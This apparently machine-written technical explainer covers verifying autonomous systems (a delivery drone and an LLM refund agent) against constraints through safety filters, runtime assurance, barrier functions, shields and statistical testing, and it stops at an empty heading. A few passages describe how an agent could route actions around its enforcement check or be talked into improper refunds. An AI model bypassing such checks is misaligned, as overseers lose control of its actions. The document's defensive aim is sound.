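# Verifying that autonomous systems keep to their constraints when operating conditions change

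## What is being verified, and why conditions matter

A governed autonomous system chooses its own actions within constraints that people set. Examples include delivery drones, driverless taxis, and the software agents that companies build on large language models to answer customers or move money. People put the constraints into a specification, a written or formal statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification, in the broad sense, means finding out whether the system's realised behaviour keeps to that specification. Realised behaviour is what the system does in use, which can differ from what its design led people to expect.

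Engineers can check every case for a simple machine before it leaves the factory, but they usually can't do this for an autonomous system. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno point out in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that exhaustive methods do not scale to systems of realistic size, and that nobody can determine at design time how a machine-learning component will behave at run time. An agent built on a language model is harder still to verify because it can take different steps on two runs of the same task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that "there is no single behavior to verify". Evidence therefore has to come from partial sources, each covering some set of conditions, and it may not apply when the system is used in other conditions.

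### Two running examples

A delivery drone carries parcels across a town and lowers them on a line. Its specification has two clauses. The drone must stay above 10 metres between take-off and landing, and it must stay inside a permitted area marked on a map.

Engineers use two layers to keep the drone to these clauses. The shaping layer consists of training, rewards and instructions that make acceptable actions more likely, without blocking the others. Here the flight controller learned in simulation, where it gained reward for quick deliveries and lost reward for flying close to the floor or the boundary. The filtering layer is a separate check that passes, changes or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. In a physical controller this layer is called a safety filter, and it changes a command only as much as needed to keep the system in a safe set of states. De Niza and colleagues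 built one for a similar drone. Their filter passes commands that keep the drone inside the fence and replaces any that would take it outside with a safe command, such as hovering. They added another component for when the main software produces no command by its deadline, because a late correction can also let the drone out.

Both layers depend on satellite positions, height readings, the map, and a model of how quickly the drone can stop. The drone's operating conditions are everything outside its decision-making component that affects the outcome, including wind, rain, the parcel's weight, the battery's age and the radio link.

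The other example is an office software agent that handles complaints for an online shop and may issue refunds only under written rules. It may refund an order up to 30 days after delivery, never for more than the customer paid in total, and above €200 only once a manager has approved. The shaping layer is the training of the underlying language model plus a standing instruction that contains the refund policy. The filtering layer is a small program between the agent and the payment system, which looks up the order and pays, refuses or forwards the request to a manager. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists measures like these among the usual safeguards, including permissions for each tool, spending caps and human approval of irreversible actions. The agent and its check use the order database, a tracking feed from the delivery company and the customer's messages. The operating conditions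 include the mix of requests, all the connected systems and the customers, some of whom will try to talk the agent into a payment.

A software agent can often work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can touch and therefore what a mistake can affect. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) states that "No sandbox contains a physical action". For a drone, the check therefore has to come before the movement.

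### What shaping and filtering can each do

Shaping an agent's behavior through instructions or training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent told never to email customer data without approval. The instruction makes such an email less likely, but no mechanism stops it if the agent goes ahead. If good instructions reduce the chance of an improper refund to one in 10,000 requests, a shop with 50,000 requests a month should still expect about five improper refunds a month. Training has the same limit, even when the training objective includes a budget for unsafe events. The budget constrains an average over many runs, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, that staying within budget on average does not make any single run safe.

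A filter can reduce the probability that a forbidden action is carried out to zero, because it refuses the action however likely the agent was to propose it. This guarantee holds only relative to a formal specification, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses "runtime shielding" for a filter that modifies or overrides commands, and "runtime assurance" for a closely related design in which a simple, well-verified fallback controller takes over when the main one is about to break a constraint.

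Shaping is still useful with the filter in place. A filter that intervenes constantly makes a drone fly jerkily, and a strict refund check turns away some customers who deserve their money back. Better shaping makes these problems less frequent.

Both layers are attempts to produce good behaviour, but neither is evidence of how the system actually behaved. Gao and colleagues make this distinction when they say that evaluation tests safety claims while safety mechanisms limit risk. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) builds it into a design, with a preventive part that controls what an agent does and an evidential part that accepts its output only on verifiable evidence. If the refund check refused nothing for a month, the agent may have proposed only proper refunds, or a configuration error may have routed every payment around the check. We cannot tell which happened from the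 fact that the shop installed the check.

### Four questions about the check

A constraint can fail in use for different reasons, and evidence that rules out one is often irrelevant to the others. Four questions distinguish these reasons.

1. *Does every action reach the check?* The share of a system's actions that pass through a check at all is its action coverage. For the drone, a maintenance mode that sends commands straight to the motors lowers it. For software agents the gap can open during operation, since an agent that can write code can write a function that calls a tool directly. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the check and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through it. They regard only the enforced kind as a basis for guarantees, and they concede that even this assumes the agent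 stays inside the environment that the check controls.

2. *Does the check decide correctly when its inputs are right?* A filter that merely compared the drone's present height with 10 metres would act too late, because a sinking drone needs room to stop. Say it sinks at 3 metres per second, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and receives a new command every tenth of a second. It falls 0.3 metres before the next command takes effect and another 1.5 metres while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). Add half a metre of margin, the extra distance from a limit that a safety filter keeps to absorb errors in its model, and the filter has to start braking at 12.3 metres. The refund check can go wrong in its own way. Three refunds of €70 on a €100 order each look fine alone, and only a check that keeps a record of earlier payments will stop the second. Kaptein and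 colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations worry about have this form: each step is harmless and the sequence is not.

3. *Are its inputs and its model right under present conditions?* Suppose cold weather has weakened the battery, so that the drone can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It now needs 2.25 metres to stop. The filter still uses the old figure and starts braking at 12.3 metres, and the drone bottoms out at 9.75. The code contains no error. In the shop, the equivalent is a copy of the order database that is a day old and lacks yesterday's refund. Gao and colleagues add a warning about shared data: one outdated estimate can mislead the planner and the filter together, in which case two layers give less protection than their number suggests.

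4. *Does the written constraint express what was wanted?* The 10-metre floor exists to keep the drone away from people and roofs. If its author measured height from the launch pad, the drone can obey the rule perfectly and pass 2 metres above the ground on a hill that rises 8 metres. A 30-day limit can likewise deny a refund on a product that its maker recalls after two months. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that for many tasks designers find it hard to put the nuances of their intentions into precise, mathematical language.

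Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of specification, according to MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. The ideal specification is what the creators have in mind, the design specification is the objective that training explicitly optimises, and the revealed specification is how the system actually performs, which this text calls realised behaviour. The question about the written constraint is how far it is from the ideal specification.

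### Verification and validation

Engineers make a similar, older distinction between verification and validation. Verification, in its narrow sense, means showing that a product complies with its requirements. Validation means showing that the product "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment", in the wording of NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*. A drone required to stay at least 10 metres above the level of its launch pad can pass verification of that requirement and still fail validation by grazing a chimney.

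Both requirements and products can be verified and validated, and Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) describe all four combinations for systems engineers. Verifying the requirements means checking that they are correct and complete as written. Validating them means checking whether they represent what the customer needs. Verifying the product means gathering objective evidence that it satisfies the requirements, and validating it means finding out whether it serves the customer when representative operators use it in a representative environment.

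Verification covers whether every action reaches the check, whether the check's inputs are right, and whether it decides correctly. Whether the rule itself is right is a question of validation, which testing against the rule cannot answer. A realistic trial can do both if the people running it look for harm the rules don't cover as well as for broken rules.

### Operational design domain and distribution shift

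Nobody can verify a system for all conditions, so engineers state the range of operating conditions in which it is meant to work, called the operational design domain. The term comes from road vehicles, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gave it legal force. Under the text as adopted in 2022, the domain includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For the drone, the range might be daylight, wind up to 10 metres per second, no ice, parcels up to 2 kilograms, and one town. A shop could also define a range for the refund agent, covering requests in English, orders from its own site, one version of the language model, and a fixed list of tools.

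*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) defines a filter's range as the set of assumptions under which its judgements are valid. Within that range, the filter keeps the system safe however badly the main controller behaves. If an assumption fails, the filter keeps running but safety is no longer guaranteed, as when a racing car's filter assumes dry asphalt and the track is wet.

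Under University of York guidance for vehicles, developers should therefore show that a vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. Detection is probably the hardest part. The drone, for example, has no sensor that detects when its braking model is out of date, and Borquez and Fisac remark that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions have stopped holding.

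Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in use. It can happen without the system leaving its operational design domain. Suppose the drone breaks its height limit once in 10,000 flights in calm air and once in 100 flights in gusts, both within its permitted wind speeds. If 1% of the test flights met gusts, the tests will show about 2 violations per 10,000 flights. In a coastal town where 30% of flights meet gusts, the same drone will commit about 31 violations per 10,000 flights. A proof that covers every permitted wind speed would still hold there, if its model of the drone is right, but the test average would not. Tests also give no violation rate for situations they did not include; as Gao and colleagues put it, success rates reflect only the conditions that someone tested.

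Weather is the familiar source of such shifts, but hardware wear, software updates and new tasks can also cause them. A chipped propeller gives less lift, and as the hardware wears, the drone's stopping distance grows a little each week. A software update can change a system overnight. When a supplier replaces the language model beneath the refund agent, the odds of an improper refund can change even if the instruction stays the same word for word, and the existing test results are for a model no longer in use. A new task can leave a gap in the filtering layer, for instance if the shop lets the agent issue store credit through a tool the check doesn't cover.

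Changes in external systems may be the easiest to miss, because they happen at another company. The delivery firm might start putting the date of the latest status update in the field that used to hold the delivery date. Old orders then look recent, and the refund check approves them even though its rules are correct.

Moving a system from the laboratory to the street changes its operating conditions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that an action acceptable in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot, or may need a person's approval where people share the space. A specification can therefore need different limits for different settings, which again raises the question of whether the written constraint is the right one.

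### Kinds of evidence

Regulators now ask for several kinds of evidence at once. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials with an audited safety management system and continuous monitoring after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). When the forum considered the drafts that March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case, which is a type of assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

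The table matches each kind of evidence with the question it suits best.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Question it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A derivation that the check keeps the system within its limits whenever certain assumptions hold | Does the check decide correctly when its inputs are right? |
| Repeated trials | Many runs under a known mix of conditions, with a count of violations | How often does the whole system break a constraint under that mix? |
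| Controlled experiments | Runs that differ in one respect, such as the wind or the presence of a filter | Do the filter's inputs and model stay right when a condition changes, and how much does the filter contribute? |
| Tests of data and algorithms | Comparison of delivered data and computed results with a trusted reference | Are the inputs right? |
| Monitoring during operation | Software that compares behaviour with the specification while the system runs | Does every action reach the check, and do the assumptions hold today? |
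| Fleet records | Violations and accidents per hour or kilometre of real use | How often do failures happen in the conditions that customers actually meet? |
| Incident investigation | Reconstruction of a single failure from logs, wreckage and interviews | Which of the four questions had the answer "no" in this case? |
| Independent audit | Outside examination of the assurance case and the evidence behind it | Does the evidence cover all four questions, including whether the written constraint suits the use? |

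## Mathematical proofs about safety filters

A proof about a safety filter shows that if certain premises hold, the system never leaves a set of safe states. The conclusion covers every state in the mathematical model and every command that the main controller could issue, including untested combinations. The premises concern hardware, weather and software, and mathematics alone cannot establish them.

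### Which states count as safe

A sinking drone can obey the 10-metre rule and already be too low to stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but is not in the safe set.

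A safe set has to be forward invariant, meaning a system that starts inside it stays inside. Whether the system stays inside depends on the controller and the actuators' limits. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, at least one command within those limits keeps the system in the set. If the system is outside the largest such set, no controller can prevent an eventual violation.

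### Switching to a fallback controller

Runtime assurance with a fallback controller follows a design called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha in 2001. The standards body ASTM International gave the parts fixed roles in its standard F3269, which it wrote with drones in mind. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, one control step runs roughly like this:

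1. The Input Manager receives sensor data, conditions it and checks it for consistency. It might compare the reported change in height with the measured vertical speed.
2. The Complex Function proposes a command. This is the standard's name for any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as the drone's learned flight controller.
3. The Safety Monitor compares the drone's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
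4. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a Recovery Function, for instance a short program that brakes and hovers. This is the fallback controller.
5. The switch sends the selected function's output to the motors in place of the learned controller's. The monitor may hand control back later.

The trigger threshold is on the safe side of the limit that the system must never cross. For the drone sinking at 3 metres per second, the limit is 10 metres and the threshold is the 12.3 metres calculated earlier. Between the two, the fallback controller flies the drone. If the drone goes below 10 metres, the assurance system itself has failed.

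ASTM defines the coverage of such a system as the set of states in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can recover from it. Suppose the fallback can stop the drone in any wind up to 12 metres per second, but the monitor works only with good satellite reception. Then the coverage excludes flying in a narrow street with poor reception, even on a calm day, and flying over an open field in a gale.

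The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The automatic ground-collision system, which needed no model of why the pilot had stopped flying, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

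Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the switching scheme correct at NASA's Langley Research Center. They used PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. Write S for the safety property, M for the condition under which the main controller may stay in charge, and G for a condition on the states that the fallback controller inherits. To show that S always holds, it is enough to prove three things:

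- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- From any safe state, every run of the main controller keeps S true, provided that the monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds. Whenever M stops holding, G holds.
- From any state in G, the fallback controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The team also proved a version in which control returns to the main controller. This version further requires M to hold again whenever control returns.

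One of their examples fits a delivery drone in a street between tall buildings, where another aircraft approaches head-on. The two must always stay more than a distance D apart, measured either along the street or across it. The fallback moves the drone sideways with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds to cover the distance D. Meanwhile the aircraft approach each other at up to twice the top speed V. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap shrinks to

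D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

If D is 20 metres, V is 10 metres per second and A is 2.5 metres per second squared, the sidestep takes 4 seconds. A monitor that checks every half second therefore has to switch at 110 metres, and one that checks every second at 120 metres.

The proof also limits how slow the checks may be. In this example, τ has to stay below the 4 seconds that the sidestep takes. In a second example, where one drone follows another, the team discovered during the proof that τ could be at most the difference between the highest and lowest speeds divided by the braking deceleration. For speeds between 2 and 8 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, that is 2 seconds. Such limits are among the more useful results of the work because hardware engineers can test sensors against them.

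Slagel and colleagues treat the main controller as a black box but assume the drone's speed has an upper bound. If a tailwind carries the drone along at 14 metres per second, the 110-metre threshold is too short and the proof no longer applies.

### Keeping a backup plan

A fallback can also be a plan that the filter renews at every step. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that allows a command only if it can find a safe sequence of further commands from the resulting state. In the paper's single-robot experiment, each such sequence ends with the robot at a standstill. The filter stores this sequence as its fallback, and if it finds no safe sequence for the next command, it blocks that command and carries out the first step of the stored one.

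The safety argument is an induction. If the filter has a safe plan now, then at the next step it either finds a new one or follows the old one, which it can extend by keeping the system still at the end. A filter that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one. The plan has to be longer than the time needed to stop, so a drone that sinks at 3 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared has to plan more than one second ahead. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are exact.

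Because the filter samples a limited number of plans, it can miss a safe one and intervene needlessly, which reduces performance but not safety. Park and colleagues also bound this error. When the filter overrides a command, the probability that a random plan from its sampling distribution would have been safe is at most a small value chosen in advance.

Under Simplex, the main controller can operate only where the fallback is certified to recover, so a conservative certificate confines a capable controller to a small region. Safety filters that instead correct commands by online optimisation can make the controls chatter, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The paper's method enlarges the certified region by switching among several fallback controllers, and in robot path-tracking tests it kept the system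 safe under injected faults.

### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters correct a command slightly instead of replacing the controller. They use a control barrier function, a formula h that gives each state a number, with h(x) ≥ 0 marking the safe set. For the drone's height rule, take h as altitude minus 10. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard condition for systems that act in discrete steps:

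h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now), with η above 0 and at most 1.

The condition limits the fraction of its remaining distance to the floor that the drone may use up in one step. Suppose η is 0.25 and each step lasts one second. At 14 metres h is 4, so the next value must be at least 3 and the next height at least 13 metres. After that, the lowest permitted heights are 12.25 metres and about 11.69 metres. The drone can keep getting closer to the floor without crossing it. If η were 1, it could drop from 14 metres to the floor at 10 metres in one step.

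At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition and the motors' limits. If the system is at 14 metres and the controller proposes a command that would take it to 13.5, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the proposed command would take it to 12, the filter returns the command that leads to 13.

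The filter can only predict the next height, so engineers add a margin ρ and require h(predicted) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now) + ρ. The true next value is the predicted one plus the model's error. If the error is no lower than −ρ, the margin covers it, and h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now) still holds. Applying the same argument at every step shows that the drone stays above the floor for the entire flight.

If the drone is at 10.4 metres and the margin is 0.3 metres, it is 0.4 metres above the 10-metre limit. Three quarters of 0.4 is 0.3, and adding the margin gives 0.6, so the filter has to make the drone climb to a predicted height of at least 10.6 metres. If a downdraught then leaves the drone 0.7 metres below a predicted 10.6, it ends up at 9.9 metres and breaks the limit. An error of −0.5 metres would also exceed the margin, but the drone would end up at 10.1 metres, still within the limit.

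The same downdraught does no harm higher up. A drone hovering at 14 metres has a predicted next height of 14 metres, and the filter requires only 13.3. An error of −0.7 metres leaves the drone at 13.3, which meets even the undiluted barrier condition. Kushwaha and Biron prove that, in general, an error beyond the margin matters only when the command narrowly meets the filter's requirement. A drone that seldom flies near its floor can therefore be safe with poor error coverage, but one that stays close to it needs the error to be within the margin at almost every step.

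Height alone is too simple a barrier for a real drone. Thrust changes vertical speed before it changes height, so a command may not affect the height at the next step. Kushwaha and Biron pair the height limit with a second barrier that combines height above the floor with vertical speed. For example, we can add the height above the floor in metres to the vertical speed in metres per second, counting descent as negative. A drone sinking at 3 metres per second at a height of 12 metres, 2 metres above the floor, then scores 2 − 3 = −1. The negative score puts it outside the permitted set, which agrees with the earlier calculation that braking had to start at 12.3 metres.

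Someone also has to show that the barrier is valid, meaning that from every state with h ≥ 0, the system has a permissible way to keep h ≥ 0. Validity can't be assumed when the barrier is a neural network or a designer's guess. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that earlier work used barrier functions for shielding without formally verifying them, and that such filters have no guarantee of correctness.

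### Shields for discrete choices

The refund agent chooses between separate actions (pay, refuse, or forward to a manager) rather than moving through space. Its rules concern the order of events, such as "Never pay more than €200 before a manager has approved." Such rules can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, next or until something else happens. A shield is a filter built from these rules. It keeps a compact record of what has happened so far, here whether a manager has approved and the total already refunded, and at each step it corrects any action that would lead to a violation.

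A shield, like the drone's filter, has to account for future violations. If a drone uses one unit of battery per street block and must never run out in the air, it has broken no rule when it is three blocks from its base with four units left. But if it flies one block farther out, it will be four blocks away with three units, and it can no longer avoid running out in the air. To build the shield, software works backwards from the forbidden states, marks each state from which the system can no longer avoid them, and blocks every action that leads to a marked state.

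Other enforcers have more freedom over timing. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can suppress, delay or insert commands. It was tested on a simulated car that must stay more than 10 metres behind another and may accelerate only when the gap is above 100 metres. The car starts 95 metres back at 10 metres per second, while the car ahead holds 50 kilometres per hour. The enforcer delays the controller's first request to accelerate from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres. Later it suppresses another request to accelerate and inserts a command to decelerate. The calculation assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so it doesn't cover hard braking by that car.

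Shields avoid delays because many systems must act at every step. According to *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025), both kinds of enforcement are fundamentally limited to safety properties, which forbid something bad from happening. "The agent eventually answers every complaint" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen. No shield can tell when this rule has been violated, because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a 14-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, which a shield can enforce if an answer is always available in time.

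For software agents, the guarantee covers only the formal rule. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a gate stands between AI agents and the cloud infrastructure they try to change. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but it gives only probabilistic assurance that an approved change is sensible. Similarly, a refund shield can guarantee that a manager approved the payment, but not that the customer's story was true.

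### What is left when a premise fails

All these proofs assume that the command passes through the filter. The barrier theorem has five other premises, and if one does not hold, the guarantee usually weakens in a way engineers can calculate.

The guarantee assumes that the model is accurate to within the margin. If the error exceeds the margin on one step, the guarantee does not hold for that step. If a drone is still above 10 metres afterwards, the full guarantee applies again at the next step. If it has already sunk to 9.9 metres, Kushwaha and Biron's theorem guarantees only that it will sink no further, not that it will return above 10.

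*The state estimate is correct.* The filter uses the reported height. If the altimeter reads a metre too high, the drone can fly at 9.5 metres while every inequality in the proof holds for the reported 10.5. Engineers can restore the guarantee if the error has a known bound. If the reading is never off by more than half a metre, for example, they can set the filter's floor at 10.5 metres and widen the margin to absorb jumps in the reading. If the error is unbounded, as with a frozen sensor, the theorem guarantees nothing about the true height. ASTM's Input Manager is meant to catch such faults before the monitor uses the data.

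*The actuators are strong enough.* At 10.4 metres, the filter required a predicted height of 10.6 metres. With a heavy parcel, full thrust might reach only 10.5. Kushwaha and Biron's filter then allows the smallest possible shortfall, here 0.1 metres, and the guaranteed next height falls from 10.3 metres to 10.2. If the shortfall exceeded 0.3 metres, the drone would no longer be guaranteed to stay above the floor. Before training, they compare the largest change in h that the actuators can cause in one step with the margin, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. They call this a heuristic. One of their tasks worked at a ratio of 1.38, and another failed at 0.91.

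The theorem assumes that everything happens on time. In the street example, the monitor checked every half second and switched at 110 metres. If an overloaded processor delays one check by a further second, the aircraft can get another 20 metres closer, which is all the separation they were supposed to keep. The theorem still holds for a monitor with τ = 1.5 seconds, but that monitor would have to switch at 130 metres.

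*Every constraint is in the filter.* A filter that contains only the height rule gives no protection at the edge of the permitted area. Kushwaha and Biron left some constraints without a barrier and used a penalty during training to discourage violations. Those constraints therefore belong to the shaping layer and have no guarantee at each step. Adding more barriers can leave no command that obeys every rule, even if each rule is easy to obey alone.

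### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks the premise about the model by comparing measurements of the real machine with the range of behaviour the model allows. Suppose a model of the drone implies that it needs between 1.4 and 1.7 metres to stop from 3 metres per second under full braking. If the drone needs 2.25 metres on a cold-weather flight, the model is wrong for cold days. The engineers can then widen the model to include weaker braking and redo the proof.

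The usual form is reachset conformance. A model's reachable set at a given moment contains every output it could produce by then, given its uncertainties. The model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the machine's at every time step, for every starting state and input. If a conformant model's reachable set contains no unsafe outputs, the machine can't produce any either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this containment as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine. It also notes that engineers can only approximate a real machine's reachable set from measurements. A finite series of tests can therefore refute conformance but can't fully establish it.

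In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) show the procedure on a car brake. They start with an ordinary model that predicts a single course of events, add uncertain terms, and compute uncertainty bounds that enclose all the measurements while keeping the reachable sets small. They ran eight braking manoeuvres from 100 kilometres per hour on a test bench, with cold, hot, dry, wet and corroded surfaces. A model fitted to six of the manoeuvres also enclosed the measurements from the other two.

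The team then doubled one setting in the software that controls brake pressure. The old model no longer enclosed the measurements between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. The disc and pads had not changed, so a software update alone was enough to stop the proof from applying to the machine. With one new measurement, the team could widen the bounds so that the model enclosed the measurements again. Until such a measurement exists, they recommend widening the bounds by engineering judgement, which they state gives no statistical guarantee.

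More tests give a stronger guarantee. If engineers fit p bounds to n test cases, the expected probability that the model encloses a new case is at least 1 − p/(n + 1). With six bounds, six test cases guarantee an expected probability of only 1/7, and guaranteeing 99% would take 599 cases. Lützow and colleagues say that eight manoeuvres are enough to demonstrate the method, but that useful guarantees would need considerably more.

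Some specifications need a stronger link between model and machine than reachset conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a disturbance pushes left or right, where it stays for the next reading. The pendulum can be on either side at any reading, but it never goes from left to right between the two. Reachable sets omit this because they describe each moment separately. They are enough for "never below 10 metres", but a rule such as "after any drop below 12 metres, climb back within three seconds" needs trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs. In the pendulum experiments, the reachset-conformant models covered 99% of unseen cases moment by moment but reproduced none as complete sequences, while the trace-conformant models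 reproduced 98%. Simulation conformance, the strictest relation, also requires the model to match the machine's internal states, which engineers must be able to measure.

The same paper states that its guarantees for unseen behaviour hold only if the measurements come from the same distribution of situations in which people later use the model. The guarantees therefore do not hold when operating conditions change.

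### The model is not the world

The one-line barrier argument covers every combination of height, speed, wind and load for a drone, whereas a test campaign can try only a few of the millions possible. Engineers also need not repeat the safety verification when they replace the main controller, however complex the new one is, as Hobbs and colleagues note. This approach may be the only practical one for large learned controllers, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement as a complement where complete verification is not feasible.

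The objection is that these proofs hold only within the model. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sudden gust, an unknown load or a slippery road undermines the filter exactly when people most need it. Because models tend to fail at dangerous moments, a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong in most dangerous situations.

Robust filters handle this by planning for the worst case within a stated range. If the drone's braking can vary between 2 and 3 metres per second squared, a robust filter always uses 2. The drone then starts braking at 13.05 metres instead of 12.3, which keeps it safe on cold days but is more cautious than necessary on warm ones. Each added condition makes the filter more cautious, and one that allows for ice, gusts, a heavy parcel and a weak battery all at once might hardly let the drone descend to deliver anything. Adaptive filters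 avoid some of this caution by estimating the current conditions in flight, but after an abrupt change their estimate is wrong until enough new data has arrived.

AL-Sunni and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their filter holds a bank of candidate models, such as one for each combination of wind and load. At every step it scores each model by how well it predicted the last few movements, keeps those that score close to the best, and requires the command to satisfy the barrier condition under every model it has kept. A wider tolerance for "close" makes the filter more cautious. At zero it uses only the best-fitting model, and at a high enough value it uses the whole bank. In simulated quadrotor flights with abrupt wind reversals and an unknown load, the filter stayed safe and reached the goal from every random starting point, while the robust and adaptive filters used for comparison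 succeeded in 0 to 88% of runs. The team also ran it on a small real drone and a model racing car.

This is a substantial answer to the objection, but the theorem behind it is also conditional. The bank must contain at least one model that does not overstate safety, the filter must have kept that model, and some command must satisfy all the models kept. Changes must also not be so abrupt that they alone put the drone in an unrecoverable state. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment, because the controller cannot determine which value would keep the right model. The theorem's premise is much weaker than assuming an accurate model, but it can still be false. If every model in a bank built for wind and parcels assumes four intact propellers, they may all overstate the safety of a drone with a chipped one.

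## Statistical evidence from repeated trials

Repeated trials can expose failures that no model predicted, such as a drone handling badly with a chipped propeller. A team runs the whole system many times, counts the violations, and calculates how high the violation rate could still be. The calculation doesn't require a model of how the drone or the refund agent's language model works, but the trials must resemble the intended use.

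### Trials without a violation

Suppose the refund agent breaks its rules on a fraction p of requests. The probability that it handles n independent requests without a violation is (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the probability of 59 clean requests in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, the team can claim with 95% confidence after 59 clean trials that the violation rate is at most 5% per request. 58 trials would be too few, because the probability would be 5.1%.

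For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. This gives the rule of three, which says that n clean trials support a bound of roughly 3/n on p. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. To show that the agent makes at most one improper refund in 10,000 requests, the shop would need about 30,000 clean trials, and someone would have to judge the outcome of each.

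Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means the test would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% probability of being within the bound. That probability also depends on how likely a bad agent was before the test.

The formula assumes independent trials, but ten rewordings of the same complaint are closer to one trial than to ten. The problem is worse in cars, because a monitor that misjudges a pedestrian will probably do so again a fraction of a second later. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between successive decisions as approximate at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly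 Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption and uses a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed.

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned about records that lack detail. A log may show that a car's monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not how many were needless interventions and how many were missed dangers. They prove that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A shop that counts its refund check's mistakes should therefore record whether each was a proper refund refused or an improper one paid.

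### Allowing some violations

A test that permits no violations often rejects acceptable systems. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% is well below a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a violation.

The exact binomial test allows a few violations but requires more trials. The team calculates the probability of k or fewer violations if the true rate were exactly 5%, and passes the system only if that probability is at most 5%. In 100 trials at a true rate of 5%, the probability of no violations is 0.6% and the probability of exactly one is 3.1%. These add up to 3.7%, so the system can pass with one violation but not with two, which would raise the total to 11.8%. Kushwaha and Biron, who use the test to certify learned flight controllers, give the limits as 1 violation in 100 trials, 4 in 200 or 8 in 300. An agent with a true rate of 2% passes the 300-trial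 version about 85% of the time.

The team has to set the number of trials before testing starts. If the system fails the test after 100 trials, and the team adds another 100 and repeats the test, a bad system gets a second chance to pass by luck.

### Very rare events

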